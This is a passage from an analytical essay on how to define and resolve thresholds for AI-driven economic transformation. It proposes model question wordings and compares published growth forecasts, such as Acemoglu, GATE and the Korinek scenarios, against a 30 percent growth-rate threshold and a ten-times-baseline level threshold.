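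A threshold of 15 or 25 percent includes the ten-year jump and excludes the recovery, as long as the previous-peak clause stays. A doubling in four years only just excludes the recovery, because growth can be measured from the bottom of the slump. If output had fallen to 56 percent of the baseline path instead of 60 percent, the rebound would have counted as a doubling. In *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), Metaculus uses the same measure to ask whether a four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling. For the jump, the answer is clearly "Yes" after four years. The recovery produces neither doubling, and the title does not cover that case.

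Karnofsky's level threshold also captures the fifty-year jump, which R and L both miss. The threshold is four times the 2024 value of output, which is only 2.2 times the baseline after 20 years because baseline growth alone would raise output 1.8-fold. By then, the fifty-year jump reaches 4.5 times its starting value and meets the threshold, while permanent 6 percent growth reaches 3.2 times and does not.

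The choice of data can decide a close case. Manifold's 30 percent question accepts a figure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another credible institution, so a single source that put growth at 30.1 percent could turn the ten-year jump into a "Yes". Naming one source and one backup avoids this. Barnett's earlier bet with Ted Sanders has a deliberate "either" rule that also counts a 30 percent rise in world energy use over its previous peak, so the jump would qualify if energy use grew slightly faster than output.

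Whether growth meets a threshold also depends on the period over which it is measured. MacAskill and Moll compare each quarter's output with that of the highest quarter at least a year earlier, so a burst of growth does not have to fit within a calendar year. Suppose output rises by 15 percent between the second quarter of one year and the second quarter of the next, and is flat before and after. MacAskill would win the bet, but output in the second calendar year would be only 11 percent higher than in the first.

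Even the name of a threshold can affect forecasts. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output exceeds 115 percent of its previous peak. The median expert gave this a 16 percent chance by 2070, but only a 10 percent chance by 2100 when the survey described the same rise in output without calling it transformative AI. These answers are inconsistent, because an event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. Experienced forecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, answering 3.8 percent for 2070 and 3 percent for 2100. People probably responded to the familiar term more than to the definition, so it is safer to leave the term out of a question about output.

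### Model wordings

The wordings below cover 2026 to 2046 and can be adapted to other dates. The rate threshold is a doubling of the world economy in four years because growth at the lower end of Cotra's range would more than double it in that time, as nostramus explains in their question.

A rate threshold:

> World output meets the rate threshold if, in any calendar year from 2030 to 2046, real gross world product is at least twice its highest value in any year that ended four or more years earlier. The judge uses the World Bank's annual inflation-adjusted figures, or the International Monetary Fund's if the World Bank stops publishing them. If a figure is within 2 percent of the threshold, the judge waits a year and uses the revised figure. The result counts as an effect of AI unless a panel of three economists, named before 2027, unanimously finds that AI caused less than half of the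 growth above 3 percent a year.

"Four or more years earlier" means the judge compares output in 2030 with the highest annual output up to 2026. Measuring from the peak also prevents a recovery from a long slump from counting as a doubling here, because baseline output takes more than 23 years to double and the period lasts only 20.

A level threshold:

> World output meets the level threshold if real gross world product is at least ten times the baseline path in two consecutive calendar years, the second no later than 2046. The baseline path starts at the 2026 figure and grows by 3 percent a year. In 2046 it is 1.81 times the 2026 figure, so the threshold for that year is 18.1 times the 2026 figure. The rules on data, close results and the role of AI are the same as for the rate threshold.

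A combined wording:

> After the World Bank publishes its figures for 2046, the judge gives separate answers for "rate transformation" and "level transformation", using the two wordings above, and states the year output met each threshold. The judge also reports average yearly growth from 2041 to 2046.

Under the combined wording, both permanent 30 percent growth (a) and the ten-year jump (b) receive both labels. They differ in their final growth rate, which is 30 percent for the first and 3 percent for the second. A path where output doubles against the baseline over four years and then returns to normal growth would receive only the rate label. A tenfold jump over 19 years would receive only the level label, because output would rise just 1.8-fold in any four years.

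The other three paths receive no label, which is the right result for the recovery (e). Anyone who thinks the fifty-year jump (c) should count can replace "ten times" with "twice" in the level wording. Path (c) would then meet that wording in the early 2040s.

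## Applying both thresholds to current forecasts and data

Published forecasts rarely say whether AI will have a level effect or a growth effect, so a reader has to work this out before comparing them with a threshold. The headline figure is usually one of three things:

- a cumulative gain, such as output 1.5 percent above the baseline path by 2035
- a yearly addition to growth for a limited period, such as 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years
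- a permanent change in the growth rate, such as 1.5 percentage points a year from now on.

If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, the cumulative gain leaves output 1.5 percent higher. The limited addition leaves it about 16 percent higher after ten years, and the gap then stops widening. The permanent change has the same effect after ten years, but after fifty years output is more than double the baseline.

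Two forecasts show how easy it is to confuse output levels with growth rates. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) estimates that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which would make the total gain roughly ten times as large.

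The draft *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025 and lists the "annual excess growth" in each. This makes the forecasts easy to compare but doesn't show how long the extra growth lasts. The column also mixes extra growth with total growth. It gives "+18%" for a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, but in Cunningham's own summary, growth rises *to* about 18 percent a year, an increase of about 16 percentage points.

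Even so, twelve of the forecasts in the table lie between 0.07 and 2.8 points a year, and the other two are 18 and 30. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from whether the economists assume that automation happens once or that it continues, with the proceeds funding more automation.

### A forecast with both effects

*Machines of mind*, the 2023 article by Baily and colleagues, separates the level effect from the growth effect. The table extends its "Level" path (an 18 percent gain over ten years) and its "Level+Growth" path (the same gain plus one percentage point of growth every year) to fifty years, assuming baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year.

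| Path | Multiple of starting productivity, 20 years | Multiple of baseline, 20 years | Multiple of starting productivity, 50 years | Multiple of baseline, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.35 | 1 | 2.11 | 1 |
| Level | 1.59 | 1.18 | 2.48 | 1.18 |
| Level+Growth | 1.93 | 1.44 | 4.06 | 1.93 |

The extra point of growth takes about 17 years to contribute as much as the one-time gain, but by year 50 it contributes far more. Neither path comes close to a threshold. On the higher path, growth peaks at about 4.2 percent a year, and output would take about 54 years to reach twice the baseline and 218 years to reach ten times the baseline.

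The 18 percent rise in total productivity comes from multiplying an assumed 30 percent gain from AI among cognitive workers by their 60 percent share of the economy. The extra percentage point of growth has weaker support. Baily and colleagues argue that more productive researchers and managers speed up innovation in the same proportion, so that a 20 percent gain would raise growth from 2 to 2.4 percent. By the same reasoning, a 30 percent gain would raise growth from their baseline of 1.5 percent to 1.95 percent, an increase of less than half a point. The higher path would then reach 1.47 times the baseline after fifty years instead of 1.93 times.

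In that 2023 article, Korinek and his coauthors expected faster innovation "in perpetuity", but the 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find. In these scenarios, a lasting 1 percent increase in research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent. A 30 percent increase would therefore leave technology about 10 percent above its baseline in the long run, with no lasting change in growth. Under these assumptions, the "Growth" half of the 2023 forecast is also a level effect, and it takes decades to arrive. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate this effect, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

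### Forecasts that treat AI as a one-time gain

The lowest forecasts mostly follow a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each:

**gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy affected × average cost saving**

In his 2024 draft, Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With a 27 percent saving on labor costs, and labor making up somewhat more than half of total costs, productivity rises by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. The version published in 2025 lowers this limit to 0.66 percent. Output would rise more than productivity, since firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the gain in gross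 domestic product as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

Arnon uses the same method but estimates that 40 percent of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure. Much of the difference comes from tasks in which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work. Arnon counts them as exposed, while Acemoglu leaves them out because he reads the underlying score as meaning exactly 50 percent. Arnon also assumes that AI will improve, raising the average saving on labor costs from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades.

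In his forecast, the level effect appears as a temporary rise in yearly growth. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. This boost then shrinks as firms run out of profitable new uses. Productivity is 1.5 percent above the baseline in 2035, nearly 3 percent above it in 2055 and 3.7 percent above it in 2075.

A small growth effect remains because industries that use more AI also tend to have faster productivity growth, and they come to make up a larger share of the economy. This adds just under 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, which accounts for nearly all of the gain between 2055 and 2075. At that pace, productivity would take well over 5,000 years to reach ten times the baseline.

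These forecasts are weak evidence against a transformation because their method could hardly predict one. If labor accounts for 60 percent of costs, and AI did every task in the economy and reduced labor costs to zero, the formula would give a gain of only 60 percent. It works well for small changes but leaves out what happens when cheap machines multiply and take over further tasks. Arnon also omits new products and any effect of AI on innovation. According to Cunningham's summary, a 2025 International Monetary Fund study forecasts a gain of about 1 percent for Europe, and limits that forecast to five years because the method does not capture longer-term transformation.

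Several widely quoted figures are now out of date. The OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. Its 2025 study gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries that use AI heavily. The Goldman Sachs forecast and *Machines of mind* both appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release. Korinek and colleagues now place forecasts of that size in the middle of three scenarios that share the same model.

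### Models in which automation continues

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require. As computing power grows, AI can do more complex tasks. If it automates all work within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. In a faster scenario, full automation takes five years and output doubles every four years, or grows about 19 percent a year. Their third scenario has no upper limit on how complex tasks can be, so some always remain for people and the economy carries on much as before. The result therefore depends heavily on whether task complexity has an upper limit.

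Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a loop from economic growth back to AI development. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and software. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for further investment.

Once effective compute passes a starting point, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people were doing at the start. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore automates tasks at a constant pace, which investment from a growing economy can speed up.

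In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report results from a model they both worked on. With the model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more.

GATE's default settings imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer in their work on weak links. Even at 0.6, automating 30 percent of human tasks and then stopping would multiply the economy's total labor input by at most 2.5, assuming that displaced workers move to other tasks. If output rose by the same factor, it could grow at 20 percent a year for only about five years. Fast growth lasts longer in GATE because automation continues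 past 30 percent.

The 30 percent growth in GATE may not last forever. The model caps the efficiency of hardware and software, and it caps total computing power because computers give off heat, so the digital workforce cannot keep growing indefinitely. GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. Unless ordinary machines could drive growth on their own once that workforce stopped growing, output would eventually level off. In that case, the 30 percent growth would be a transition to a much higher level of output, though it would still meet a growth-rate threshold while it lasted.

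### How far to trust GATE

Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's near-term figures, and they consider its default forecast of 23 percent world economic growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". To make the forecasts more conservative, they added three optional settings, which assume that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, but it still becomes explosive around full automation.

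Ege Erdil, whom Cunningham describes as the lead author, has doubts about the timing too. He doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years, and says "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer". But he also says that the model produces such growth under some reasonable assumptions.

The model's investment figures give a stronger reason for doubt. GATE calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, which is one-fiftieth as much. They explain the high figure by noting that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward would be worth an enormous investment. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but accept that the model may be wrong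 in ways that investors can see.

In either case, the default growth path starts with investment that did not happen, so its dates cannot be right. The link between automation and growth does not depend on those dates and could still hold.

Critics disagree about whether GATE overestimates or underestimates growth. Skeptics say it omits the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers think it underestimates growth because it leaves out a rapid loop in which AI improves its own software without much more hardware. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it isn't justified to be nearly certain that explosive growth will happen this century, or that it won't. Many economists who expect small effects over the next ten years could accept this modest conclusion.

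GATE and the model by Korinek and Suh are also not independent evidence. Epoch AI describes its treatment of automation in GATE as similar to theirs, and both models assume that more computing power will let AI do increasingly complex tasks. Both forecasts fail if that assumption is wrong.

### Scenarios for 2030

The 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, fill part of the gap in Cunningham's table. They run to 2030, assign no probabilities, cover only cognitive work, and assume no rapid progress in robotics. Growth is 2 percent a year in the baseline scenario.

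| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output above the baseline path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Output growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year (1.0% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so 15.4 percent means output rises by about 16.6 percent in a year. Even the extreme scenario reaches little more than half of a 30 percent threshold, and its growth is about eight times the baseline rate, short of ten times. It meets the definition that Wladawsky-Berger attributes to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because productivity grows at seven times its usual rate and the definition requires three to five times.

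Most of the gain in the extreme scenario is a level effect still under way. The number of tasks that AI can help with and the share of firms' work that uses it both follow S-shaped curves, which eventually flatten. Faster innovation contributes very little, with the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent above its baseline in 2030. The size of the gain depends on how easily the economy can add machines and data centers. Output is 21 percent above the baseline if capital is slow to respond and 43 percent if its supply is unlimited.

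If growth stayed at its 2030 rate, which the scenario does not imply, output would reach ten times the baseline around 2045.

### The forecasts against both thresholds

The next table applies thresholds of 30 percent output growth in one year and output at ten times the baseline path. It includes the forecasts from before 2025 for comparison.

| Forecast | Kind of effect | Size and horizon | 30% growth? | Ten times the baseline? |
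|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Level | World output up 7% over ten years | No | No |
| Baily and colleagues (2023), "Level" | Level | Productivity up 18% over ten years | No | No |
| Baily and colleagues (2023), "Level+Growth" | Level and growth | The same 18%, plus one point a year permanently | No | After about 218 years |
| Acemoglu, 2024 draft | Level | Productivity up at most 0.71% over ten years | No | No |
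| Acemoglu, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published version | Level | Productivity up at most 0.66% over ten years | No | No |
| Korinek and Suh (2024), as Cunningham reports them | Faster growth through full automation | About 18% a year, with full automation within 20 years | No | After about 16 years at that rate |
| Arnon | Level, with a tiny growth effect | Output up 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 | No | No |
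| Epoch AI, GATE default | Faster growth, probably transitional | Above 30% a year once AI automates 50 to 70% of tasks | Yes | About ten years after growth reaches 30% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Mostly level | Output up 1.6% by 2030 | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Mostly level | Output up 8.3% by 2030 | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Mostly level | Output up 32.4% by 2030, growing by 15.4% a year | No | Not by 2030 |

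GATE is the only forecast in the table that meets the rate threshold. Korinek and Suh's forecast falls far below it but would meet the level threshold if growth lasted long enough. For all the others, the choice between the two thresholds makes no practical difference. The choice would matter more if the thresholds were lower. For example, the extreme scenario would meet a rate threshold of 15 percent but not a level threshold of twice the baseline by 2030.

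### What people expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They did not ask about economic growth directly, but instead ran each person's answers through their model.

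The median result was output 8.6 percent above the baseline in 2030, with growth of 5.3 percent a year. The middle half of responses implied growth of between 3 and 10 percent, so even fairly optimistic answers fell well short of the 30 percent threshold. Views about AI itself varied much more. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. Similarly, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would.

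These figures are what respondents' answers imply under one model, and only 3,259 people answered all the questions the model uses. The model also cannot generate explosive growth from automated research, so it might produce a low growth figure even for someone who expected such growth.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differ mainly over how very capable AI would affect the economy. More news about AI's abilities may therefore do little to bring the forecasts closer together.

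Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario that economists built from forecasts of this kind, in which American productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. That would leave productivity only about 3.5 percent above its earlier trend, far too small a change to meet either threshold. But if the faster growth continued alongside full employment, the government deficit in 2035 would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent.

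### Current growth and productivity

Recent growth is close to its usual range. American productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year in the decade before May 2026, according to Axios. MIT estimates that since 1947 productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year on average, and output by about 3 percent. Figures from Kose and colleagues imply that world output per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. Adding about one percentage point for population growth gives total growth of roughly 2.6 percent. World growth would have to rise more than elevenfold to reach 30 percent.

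The starting values in the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how close output is to the level threshold. They assume that in mid-2026 AI can help with 14 percent of the economy's tasks, that people use it for a tenth of that work, and that productivity on this work rises by 35 to 57 percent. Their formula gives a total factor productivity gain of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Output may have risen somewhat more, but it is far below ten times the baseline.

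These numbers provide little evidence about which forecast is right. All three scenarios have the same AI use in mid-2026, and they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues conclude that today's data rule out none of them. Arnon's forecast is just as hard to test so far, because an addition of 0.09 points in 2027 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly fluctuations.

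Official figures may also miss some early gains. Baily and colleagues point out that statisticians sometimes assume the output of cognitive work rises in proportion to hours worked, which rules out any measured gain in productivity. New technologies can even lower measured productivity at first, while firms spend time and money on training and reorganization that do not count as output.

Better data would help show how large the effect is, but they could not yet distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. On the "Level+Growth" path in *Machines of mind*, productivity grows by 4.2 percent a year in the first decade. A pure level effect of 30 percent, spread over the same ten years, would produce the same growth. The paths diverge only in the eleventh year, when growth falls to 1.5 percent with the pure level effect and 2.5 percent on the "Level+Growth" path.

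Random variation would delay the answer further. If yearly productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, an observer would need about nine years of data after the transition, or about nineteen years from the start of the transition, to be reasonably confident that a one-point difference was real. A larger growth effect would show up sooner, but only once the level effect was complete.

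Arnon finds that 40 to 50 percent of workers typically use a major new technology within ten years of its introduction, after which adoption slows sharply. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so if AI follows the same pattern, its use at work will start to level off in the early 2030s. Economists could only then begin to check whether AI's contribution to growth fades, as the light bulb's did and as Arnon expects.
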